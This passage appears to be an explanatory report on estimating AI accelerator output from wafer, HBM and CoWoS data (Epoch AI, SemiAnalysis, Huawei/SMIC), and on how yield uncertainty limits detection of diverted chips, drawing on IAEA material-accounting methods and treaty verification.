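logic wafers = accelerators × logic dies per accelerator ÷ (gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The wafers for a chip sold in April may have left the factory in January, so Epoch AI also dates demand earlier than the sale, by 10 weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory. Since a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns ten-thirteenths of the logic wafers to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. For packaging and memory, it uses a simpler split of two-thirds and one-third.

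Epoch AI starts each delay at the stage the supply figure measures. TSMC earns its revenue on finished wafers, so Epoch AI starts the delay for logic wafers when they are finished and leaves out the months spent making them. Published CoWoS figures measure how many wafers the packaging line can handle, so Epoch AI starts the packaging delay when a chip enters that line.

Estimates of the logic delay in its sources range from eight to 14 weeks. The length of the delay affects estimates of wafer use because production is growing quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, the four companies' spending on logic wafers rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7.0 billion in 2025, or about 23% a quarter. At that rate, if the true delay is 14 weeks, the companies used about 6% more wafers in a given quarter than one would estimate by assuming a 10-week delay.

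Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has built but not sold. Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to graphics processors, in line with the processors' share of revenue. Companies record inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI divides this value by an estimated production cost per chip to estimate the number of chips. It assumes that about 70% of unfinished chips have reached packaging and therefore used memory as well as logic.

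Two batches of unsold chips show how large this correction can be. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000–700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. In a separate analysis of Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, so the two batches together equal about 30% of sales. An outsider who compared wafers with sales alone would be unable to account for more than a million chips.

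The H20 figure matches independent reports of how many chips the restrictions affected, which Epoch AI counts as support for its cost estimates. But this match is a weak test of yield, because logic is a small part of a chip's cost. An H200 costs $3,480 to make. At $18,500 a wafer and 63 dies per wafer, its logic die costs about $590 if the die yield is 50% and $345 if it is 85%, a difference of only 7% of the chip's cost.

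### Why the totals do not reveal yield

Epoch AI assumes a range of die yields for each chip rather than calculating yield from its data. The range is typically within 50–85% for advanced processes and lower for larger dies, and Epoch AI runs its model many times with values drawn from these ranges. The assumed yield greatly affects the wafer count. A million single-die accelerators, at 63 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, take 32,700 wafers if the die yield is 50% and 19,300 if it is 85%.

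To calculate yield instead of assuming it, an outsider would need a separate count of the wafers used for one product. If the million accelerators took 25,000 wafers, the die yield was 65%. If that count could be off by 10% either way, the yield could be anywhere from 60% to 73%. TSMC's revenue figures don't provide a count for one product because they combine all customers of a process generation, including those that make phone and computer chips.

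AI accelerators are a small part of that total. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of advanced logic supply in 2025, or roughly 380,000 of 3.8 million wafers. If their true die yield was 56% instead of the 70% assumed in the model, they would have used about 95,000 more wafers, or 12.5% of the supply. The total would be unchanged if everyone else had used about 3% less, and outsiders could not rule that out without seeing TSMC's order book.

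Memory and packaging totals constrain estimates much more tightly. The same four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so an estimate with too many packages soon exceeds the available supply. This helps check the number of accelerators but not the die yield, because yield doesn't affect how much memory a package needs.

Assigning wafers to products is a separate source of error. If an analyst wrongly attributes 1% of all advanced wafers to AI chips, the estimate for AI chips is off by 10%. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm-generation wafers than all four AI designers together, so a modest error in estimating how many wafers iPhones use could look like a large change in accelerator yield.

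Outsiders can't settle the question from capacity bookings either, because customers can change which chips they make. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the US think tank Institute for Progress, describes how large customers reserve capacity years ahead but choose the products later. In March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips. TSMC can also convert production lines from one generation to the next, since 85–90% of the tools are the same.

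Wafer totals may become more informative as AI takes a larger share of output. The Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will use about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. But forecasts of TSMC's 3 nm capacity at the end of 2026 range from 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month.

### When analysts agree

Epoch AI compares its results with those of other analysts. Its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter:

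| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Wafer price that would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 is one reason for the gap, since the average price probably varies with the mix of customers and versions of the process. The last column shows the average price implied by dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count. For price alone to explain the gap, it would have to be above $22,000 in two quarters, which is the top of Epoch AI's own range. Epoch AI uses a price of about $19,000 when it estimates what the designers spent on 3 nm wafers, and using that price here would widen the gap by about five percentage points.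 Yield does not affect the gap because both firms are counting wafers.

The packaging estimates are mostly closer to each other. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, their estimates are 55,000 and 52,000. They differ more on Google, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers in 2025 and JP Morgan 96,000. JP Morgan lists these wafers under Broadcom, Google's design partner, and may have included chips that Broadcom designs for other customers.

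Epoch AI treats such agreement as support for its method because it considers the estimates independent, but some are less independent than they look. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures largely from SemiWiki, then checks its results against SemiWiki's estimates that AMD accounted for 8% of CoWoS demand and Google for 13%. If SemiWiki has overestimated capacity, the error affects both sides of the comparison, and the percentages may still match. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell which inputs it shares with Epoch AI.

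Suppose three analysts each estimate a yield and each is typically wrong by 20%. If their errors are independent, the average of the three is typically wrong by about 12%, because some of the errors cancel. If all three took the yield from the same newsletter, the average is still typically wrong by 20%, and their close agreement makes it look more reliable than it is. Analysts often borrow figures from one another. The Institute for Progress uses Epoch AI's sales estimates to estimate how many H200s Nvidia may export to China, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production in its work on Huawei.

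### What is left over

Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' use from total supply and calls the remainder "Other". This remainder may include idle production lines, chips for designers that Epoch AI does not track, stocks held by suppliers and partners, and estimation errors, so it is not simply spare capacity. An "Other" of zero also does not prove that the four designers used everything, because a timing error can push estimated demand up to the limit of supply.

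The remainder is sometimes informative. In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder ("Other") rose to 36% of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The remainder fell to 15% in the next quarter. Analysts needed shipment data to explain the jump, because the remainder alone could not show where the memory went.

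Estimates for a single quarter can also be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025, and in many runs of its model they used more packaging capacity than existed. Its annual estimates are more reliable, with almost no chance that demand exceeded supply in 2025 for CoWoS and about a 5% chance for HBM. For logic wafers, where "Other" is about 90% of supply, a hidden stock of AI dies would be too small to notice.

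### Huawei's bank of TSMC dies

Yield is much harder to estimate for the Chinese technology company Huawei than for Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend accelerators contain dies from two foundries, and the public evidence on their production comes largely from analysts' models and anonymous sources. The Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two of the same kind, each about 665 mm².

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Huawei stockpiled the dies and used them while SMIC, its Chinese supplier, increased production. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

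These two figures give a rough estimate of TSMC's yield if they refer to the same wafers and all 2.9 million dies work. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer. If each wafer cost $10,000, Huawei would have bought 50,000 wafers with 4 million dies on them, and 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of 73%. At $9,000 a wafer the yield would be 65%, and at $12,000 it would be 87%. Outsiders rarely have both a payment and a die count, and even here the estimate depends on a wafer price they have to guess.

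The number of chips these dies can make depends on how many are lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converts the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million other chips with two dies each. This uses every die, so it allows for no packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of Huawei's packages work, which would mean about 370,000 fewer chips.

The die bank also makes it hard to infer SMIC's yield from Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of the 2024 chips had one die, the two years' shipments contain about 2 million dies. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million, which is fewer than it got from TSMC. Huawei probably used some SMIC dies, but it could have shipped all of these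 chips without them, so the shipments put no lower limit on SMIC's yield.

### What people say about SMIC's yield

Published views of SMIC's yield differ widely. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for Ascend chips as low as 5%. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* uses a yield described only as below 50% in a hypothetical calculation. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields poor and blame an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend die. They describe the yields in their own forecast as conservative and lower than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

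Epoch AI uses the example of a smaller Huawei chip, a 137 mm² phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 18% for the 665 mm² Ascend die and the Seeds formula gives 32%, both before harvesting. An outsider who knew the phone chip's exact yield could therefore still be wrong about the Ascend's by nearly a factor of two.

Forecasts of SMIC's output depend on both its yield and the share of its wafers used for Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would require more than 10 million working dies. SMIC could supply 10 million dies from 20,000 wafers a month at a 52% yield, or at a 17% yield from 60,000 wafers a month, which is their estimate of its entire advanced capacity in 2026. Even if Huawei did produce that many chips, outsiders still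 could not tell whether SMIC had used a small share of its wafers at a high yield or a large share at a low yield.

Errors in units add to the confusion. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but that many wafers would produce only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. 3DTested puts the output from the same number of wafers at several million chips a year, which is possible. Patel and colleagues also write that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but elsewhere they write that Huawei's total would have been 1.175 million chips if memory had not been a constraint.

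### Comparing the production estimates

In September 2025, Bloomberg published a competing set of figures from anonymous sources. According to the summary in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carries the Bloomberg story, adds that the projections include dies Huawei already had in stock and rely on internal estimates of yield, so they do not measure what SMIC would produce in either year.

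| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Finished chips, including 653,000 910Cs | 805,000 | Limited by memory |
| Bloomberg, in Asia Business Daily | 2025 | 910Cs only | About 300,000 | Huawei's plans and internal yield estimates |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 910Cs with Chinese-made memory | 250,000–300,000 | Limited by memory |
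| Bloomberg, in Asia Business Daily | 2026 | 910Cs only | About 600,000 | Huawei's plans and internal yield estimates |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Finished chips of several models | 1.5 million | Memory supply for each model |

Even within one row, the count depends on the unit. The 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025 contain about 1.46 million dies, and at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would have used 1.82 million dies to make them. A journalist could truthfully use any of these three numbers in a headline about the same production.

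Bloomberg's figure for 910C output in 2025 is 54% lower than that of Patel and colleagues, but its figure for 2026 is at least twice as high as theirs. Bloomberg's sources expected output to double in 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected it to fall by more than half. A steady disagreement about SMIC's yield would make the same side's figure higher in both years, so the 2025 gap probably has another cause.

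Memory explains the reversal better. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei had more than enough logic dies in 2025, and that its stock of foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year. In their model, a higher die yield at SMIC would have added to the die bank but not to the number of finished chips. Packaging yield could still matter, but to explain the whole gap in 2025, it would have to be less than half as high in Huawei's internal figures as in Patel and colleagues' model. Neither side has published enough to show exactly how much of the difference comes from yield. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) does not settle the question either, because it relies on SemiAnalysis's forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies will grow about 2.75-fold during 2026 and does not compare that forecast with Bloomberg's figures.

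Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is within 1% of the 805,000 from Patel and colleagues. The agreement is only weak confirmation because both analyses start from the same total of 13 million HBM stacks that China had acquired by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 also matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. But half of Epoch AI's figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plan to ship 750,000 of one model, so both numbers may come from Huawei's own targets.

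An estimate that doesn't depend on die yield can still depend on packaging yield. To estimate how many 910Cs Huawei can still make from its old memory stock, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, then subtracts the memory used in earlier chips, including failed packages. At a packaging yield of 80%, the remaining memory is enough for 280,000 chips. The same calculation gives about 475,000 chips at a yield of 95% and 150,000 at 70%. The result is sensitive to packaging yield because the remaining memory is a small difference between two large numbers, and a higher yield both increases what remains and lets Huawei make more chips from it.

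### A smaller die changes the conversion

Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of 665 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC and large dies are costly on a less mature process.

After the change, earlier conversions from wafers to chips no longer work. With the defect density from the phone-chip example, a wafer gives about 14 flawless 910C dies, enough for seven accelerators, or about 50 flawless dies of 400 mm², enough for 25. SMIC could therefore supply about three and a half times as many accelerators from the same wafers without improving its process, or about 2.4 times as many if yield follows the Seeds formula. An analyst who saw Huawei's output triple without knowing about the smaller die could easily conclude that SMIC had solved its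 yield problem or had secretly given Huawei three times as many wafers.

With the 950, memory supply has also become a weaker guide to Huawei's output. One version, the 950PR, probably uses a slower type of memory that Chinese suppliers can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory and judged it unsuitable for the leading language models. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, including 750,000 950PRs. Patel and colleagues forecast a total of only 300,000, and the 950PR explains much of the difference. An outsider who checks Huawei's output by counting HBM stacks would miss the 950PRs.

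## How many missing chips could yield uncertainty hide?

Suppose a company finishes 100,000 wafers in a year and puts two 814 mm² dies in each accelerator. At 63 gross dies per wafer, it has 6.3 million dies. It accepts 72% of them, as in the harvesting example, and builds 2.27 million packages. If 95% of the packages pass final test, the year's output is about 2.15 million accelerators. This scale is realistic for a large supplier, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

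An inspector could know the exact number of wafers and still be far off on the number of accelerators. Each percentage point of die yield changes the total by about 30,000 accelerators, and each point of packaging yield changes it by about 23,000. Miscounting the dies on a wafer by one would shift the total by 34,000.

Outsiders assume a die yield of 50–85%, which implies between 1.50 million and 2.54 million accelerators. If the inspector accepts any total in that range, a company with a true yield of 85% could divert 1.05 million accelerators, or 41% of its output, and the rest would look like the full output of a process that yields 50%. Public yield figures alone are far too vague to enforce a production cap.

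### Chance and ignorance

Factories process wafers in lots, usually of 25, which travel in one carrier and go through the same steps together. Suppose the average yield really is 72%, and the yield of each lot varies around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two lots in three fall between 67% and 77%. The year's 100,000 wafers make up 4,000 lots. If the lots vary independently, good ones offset bad ones, and the standard deviation of the average is

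5 ÷ √4,000 = 0.08 points

That is about 2,400 accelerators, or 0.1% of the total. In 19 years out of 20, output would be within 4,700 accelerators of the expected figure. If each die had an independent 72% chance of acceptance, random variation among individual dies would typically change the total by only about 500 accelerators.

Suppose the inspector assumes an average yield of 72% but the true average is 71%. The average lot then yields one percentage point less than the inspector expects, and these shortfalls add up across lots instead of cancelling out.

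| Lots | Expected accelerators | Typical error from chance | Error if the assumed yield is one point off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 539 | 37 | 7 |
| 25 | 13,466 | 187 | 187 |
| 4,000 | 2,154,600 | 2,400 | 29,900 |

For a single lot, the error from chance (random error) is much larger than the error from the wrong assumption (systematic error). The two are equal by 25 lots, or 625 wafers, and over the full year the systematic error is more than 12 times as large. This happens because random error shrinks as a share of output when output grows, while systematic error stays the same share.

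In forecasting Huawei's output, Patel and colleagues deliberately chose conservative figures for SMIC's yield and how fast it would improve, and they think SMIC will very likely do better. If it does, all their estimates will be too low, and adding several quarters together won't cancel the error. The error also grows with SMIC's advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity made Ascend dies, at about 80 per wafer, each additional percentage point of yield would add about 36,000 working dies a month at the end of 2025 and 64,000 in 2027.

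### When lots share a fault

The 0.1% figure holds only if the lots are independent, and in a real factory they are not, because they share machines, masks and chemicals. Suppose every 100 lots use the same batch of photoresist, and its quality gives all of them the same yield. The year then has 40 independent results instead of 4,000. The standard deviation of the average rises to 5 ÷ √40, or 0.8 points, which is about 24,000 accelerators and ten times the earlier figure.

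Even a weak link between lots has a large effect. If s is the standard deviation of one lot's yield, n is the number of lots and r is the correlation between the yields of any two lots, then

standard deviation of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r at zero, this gives the 0.08 points above. With r at 0.04, it gives one point, or 30,000 accelerators. A correlation of 0.04 is so weak that one lot's yield is almost useless for predicting another's. Making more wafers barely reduces the error, because it can never fall below s × √r.

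An accident can produce a bigger shortfall. Suppose a contaminated chemical cuts the yield of one lot in ten from 72% to 42%. The average falls to 69%, and the company ends the year 90,000 accelerators short. An inspector who assumed that lots vary independently would expect an average within a fraction of a point of 72%. The three-point drop would be 38 times the expected standard deviation, so the inspector would rule out chance and suspect diversion. The inspector should check whether the 400 bad lots used the same chemical.

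### How nuclear inspectors judge a shortfall

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to decide when a shortfall is suspicious at plants that handle uranium and plutonium as powder, liquid or gas. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that the operator finds at a physical inventory:

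MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At such plants, inspectors expect a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has some error and some material is hard to measure during processing. A negative MUF means the plant seems to have gained material. To judge the size of a MUF, the IAEA combines the measurement errors of all four terms into a standard error, written σMUF.

The glossary lists the relative errors that well-run plants should achieve, based on operating experience from the 1970s. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, but are higher for separate stores of scrap (4%) and for waste (25%). In the chip example, one percentage point of yield is 1.4% of output. An inspector who knew the average yield with a standard error of one point would therefore have a slightly larger relative error than the IAEA expects at a plutonium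 reprocessing plant.

The IAEA also divides systematic errors by how long they last. Short-term errors, such as those from a bad batch of photoresist, affect only part of the period. A long-term error, or bias, affects the whole period, as a wrong assumed yield would. Plants can estimate a bias by measuring standards, which are samples of known content, and then correct for it. The closest equivalent for a chip inspector is to verify the wafer-test results of some lots. With 100 lots chosen at random from the year's production, the standard error of the yield estimate would be about 0.5 percentage points. Faults shared by several lots need no separate allowance, because the sample is drawn from the same lots that the chips came from.

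The IAEA then runs a hypothesis test. It assumes that nothing is missing and checks whether measurement error could plausibly explain the MUF. An alarm when nothing is missing is a false alarm, and the IAEA generally keeps the chance of one small, for example at 1%. The detection probability is the chance that the test raises an alarm when material is missing. Lowering the threshold for an alarm increases both the detection probability and the chance of a false alarm.

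For example, a chip company could start the year with 100,000 finished accelerators in stock, be expected to make 2,154,600, ship 2,050,000 and have 150,000 left at the end. That leaves 54,600 unaccounted for. If the inspector's standard error is one yield point, or 29,925 accelerators, an honest company would show a shortfall at least this large in 3.4% of years. The shortfall would raise an alarm in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, which has a threshold of about 49,200, but not in one with a 1% rate, which has a threshold of about 69,600.

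Even when the test raises an alarm, diversion may be unlikely. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a safeguards tool, compares how well a MUF value fits a normal situation and an abnormal one. By that comparison, a shortfall of 54,600 is only 1.8 times as likely if the company diverted 98,000 accelerators as if it diverted none. The guide assumes for simplicity that the two situations are equally likely beforehand, but acknowledges that this is not quite true. If only one company in 100 diverts that many chips, the chance that this one did is still under 2%, so the alarm justifies an investigation but not sanctions.

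### The smallest loss a test would catch

An inspector who wants a false-alarm rate of 5% has to set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero. A diversion of exactly that size would raise an alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to lower the apparent shortfall as to raise it. To catch a diversion 95% of the time, the inspector needs it to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors:

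smallest detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 29,925 ≈ 98,000 accelerators

That is 4.6% of the year's output. The table shows the chance of an alarm for larger and smaller losses.

| Accelerators missing | Chance of an alarm, 5% false-alarm rate | Chance of an alarm, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 25,000 | 21% | 7% |
| 50,000 | 51% | 26% |
| 75,000 | 81% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 85% |

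Known smuggling cases give a sense of these quantities. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a US think tank, cites reports by six news outlets that together suggest smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. In one reported case, a smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. If a company diverted 2,400 accelerators before they entered its books, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

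The 98,000 figure is optimistic because it leaves out uncertainty about packaging yield. If the inspector's estimate of packaging yield also has a standard error of one percentage point, and the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 37,500 accelerators and the smallest detectable loss rises to 124,000. The calculation also assumes that the inspector's standard error is correct. If the true standard error for die yield is two points rather than one, an honest company will be flagged about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

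Verifying 100 random lots would halve the error to 0.5 points and lower the limit to about 49,000 accelerators. Even if the long-run average yield were known perfectly, yield would still vary randomly between lots, so a test based on that average could not reliably detect a loss of fewer than about 7,800 accelerators.

Chip counts also understate the computing power of newer chips. The 800,000 TPUs in Epoch AI's estimate had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. At that rate, 98,000 missing accelerators would have the computing power of about 246,000 H100s. That is more than 15,000 times the 16-H100 limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters.

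Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in a 1990 paper that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at plants that process plutonium in bulk, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded*. The goals refer to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If a plant processes 1,000 kg a year and its material balance has a standard error of 1%, or 10 kg, the smallest loss a test would reliably detect is 33 kg, about four times the significant quantity.

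The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that an advisory group proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and that the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements. The agency did not derive them from what its instruments could achieve. The goals cover the quantity of nuclear material, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. A detection limit for chips also needs a time limit. An annual test that catches a loss of 98,000 accelerators may do so almost a year after the first of them began training a model.

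### Small losses, repeated

A company that knows about the annual test could take a few accelerators every month instead of many at once. The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material, so it also looks for trends in material unaccounted for (MUF) and adds up the values from several periods, which it calls cumulative MUF.

In the example, the company should make about 180,000 accelerators a month, and each percentage point of yield accounts for 2,500 of them. Suppose it diverts 2,500 every month, and the inspector's errors are independent from month to month. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 26% chance of catching the diversion in a given month and a 97% chance of catching it at least once in a year. But an honest company would also face at least one false alarm in 46% of years. If the inspector raises the threshold so that this happens in only 5% of years, the chance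 of catching the diversion within a year drops to 47%.

Adding up the months works better. Independent monthly errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the 12-month total is 2,500 × √12, or about 8,600. The diverted total of 30,000 is about three and a half times that. A single test at the end of the year would catch it 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The inspector can look for diversion before the end of the year with a sequential test, which checks a running total after every balance. In a version E. S. Page published in 1954, the inspector adds each month's shortfall to the total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an allowance of 1,250 accelerators and an alarm when the total reaches 10,000, an honest company would trigger a false alarm about once in 28 years. A company that diverts 2,500 accelerators a month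 would trigger the alarm after about eight months on average, by which time it would have taken about 21,000.

These gains disappear if the error is the same every month. If the inspector's assumed yield is always one point too high, an honest company appears 2,500 chips short every month, just like one stealing that many, and also triggers Page's test after about eight months. Adding up the months lowers the smallest detectable annual loss to about 28,000 chips if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 98,000 if the bias is constant. Frequent balances are therefore much more useful if the inspector measures yield afresh for each one.

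### Dies can be counted one by one

Nuclear inspectors tolerate some material unaccounted for (MUF) because powders can't be counted. According to the IAEA glossary, MUF should be zero at a site that holds only separate items, and any other value points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake.

Wafers, dies and packages are separate items, so inspectors can count them. The one-point error in the example arises only because the inspector predicts how many dies are good instead of counting them. If the factory keeps its rejects, the inspector can count those too and doesn't need to estimate yield. Counting also works for shipments between sites. If a fab ships 100 dies and the packaging plant receives 95, five are missing. Nuclear inspectors have a harder task when one plant ships a drum of uranium oxide as 100 kg and the next measures 95 kg, because they have to decide whether measurement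 error explains the difference.

A dishonest company can still make its records balance. The IAEA distinguishes between "diversion into MUF", in which the operator passes off the missing material as measurement error, and "diversion into D", in which the operator falsifies the records and only a fresh measurement by inspectors can reveal the loss. It also watches for "MUF tuners", such as entries for discarded material, which an operator could use to set MUF to any value if nobody checked them. A chip company could use its count of rejected dies in this way, by listing diverted working dies as rejects.

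To catch this, the inspector has to check that the rejects exist and really are defective, but a sample is enough. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of false items the diversion would need, and β is the accepted chance of picking none of them. The example factory has about 1.76 million rejected dies. To build 1,000 secret accelerators at a packaging yield of 95%, the company would have to divert about 2,100 good dies and list them as rejects. The inspector would have to check about 2,500 rejects for a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. Sampling can therefore detect a diversion almost 100 times smaller than the smallest one the yield test could reliably detect.

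This result assumes that a check always exposes a false reject. If the company filled the gaps with real scrap from elsewhere, and the inspector recognised it only half the time, the inspector would need to examine about 5,000 dies. Numbering each die would make such substitution harder and expose "borrowing", in which an operator moves the same stock between two sites so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at the same time to prevent borrowing.

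Even an exact count covers only the factories that a state declares, so numbering every die made in them would not reveal chips from a secret fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that an IAEA system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb.

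### Would an estimate within 5% be good enough?

How accurate a count must be depends on how an agreement uses it. Under one proposed deal, the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. The proposal's author argues that this would be easy to enforce, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed far more easily than they can check what a working chip is computing. Each side would still need to know how many chips the other had. The author expects intelligence agencies to estimate this to within 5% either way, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. One reason the author gives is that neither side is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist.

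A critic replied that 5% was plausible, or even likely, but hard to be confident about, and cited the 50% gap between SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's production in 2025. The critic doubts that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Records might settle the matter if governments wanted them to, but China and the United States could each reasonably distrust documents from the other's chip manufacturers, especially with little time to check them.

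Differing assumptions about memory probably explain the Huawei gap better than yield does, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, but it still shows how far apart informed outsiders' estimates can be. If die yield were the only unknown in the example, a 5% error in the number of accelerators would correspond to an error of 3.6 percentage points in yield. The public range extends 17.5 points either side of its midpoint. To get within 5%, an agency would need better evidence, such as sales records, which count finished accelerators directly and so do not depend on yield.

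The critic's stronger argument is that a small hidden share becomes a large excess when a deal destroys most chips. If each side must destroy 90% of its chips and one side has hidden 5% of its own, the critic counts that side as keeping the hidden 5% plus the permitted 10%, or 50% more than intended. The exact excess is 45% if the side destroys 90% of the chips it has declared, because it then openly keeps only 9.5% of its original total. In general, if a side hides a share h of its chips and destroys a share f of the rest, its excess over the intended number is h × f ÷ (1 − f).

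| Share to destroy | Intended remainder | Actual remainder if 5% is hidden | Excess over the intended remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

Both are right, but about different deals. An estimate within 5% is accurate enough for a deal that destroys a tenth or even half of the chips, but not for one that destroys nearly all of them. To keep the excess to 5% when each side destroys 90%, inspectors would have to ensure that neither hid more than 0.56% of its stock. In the example, that is about 12,000 accelerators, or 0.4 percentage points of die yield.

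Overestimates also cause problems. If a treaty requires each side to destroy 90% of its estimated stock of chips, and the estimate is 5% too high, an honest side must destroy 94.5% of its chips and keeps 5.5% instead of 10%. A government that expects its rival to overestimate its stock therefore has a good reason to open its production records before negotiations begin.

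## Can tracking each die close the gap?

A wafer carries a fixed number of dies, and each must end up in an accelerator, a failed package, storage, scrap, or the possession of someone unauthorized to have it. An inspector who could follow every die could replace the yield estimate with a count. Chipmakers already keep many of the necessary records because their engineers use them to trace failures to a machine, a chemical or a position on the wafer.

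### What factories already record

At wafer test, the tester gives each die a bin code, which is a number for its test result. A factory might use 1 for a die that passed, 10 for an open circuit and 11 for a short circuit. The word "bin" comes from the buckets workers once sorted dies into. Later, factories marked each failed die with a spot of ink so that the packaging plant would skip it. Now they can instead send a wafer map, a file that lists the bin code for every position on the wafer. The assembly machine then picks up only the dies with acceptable codes.

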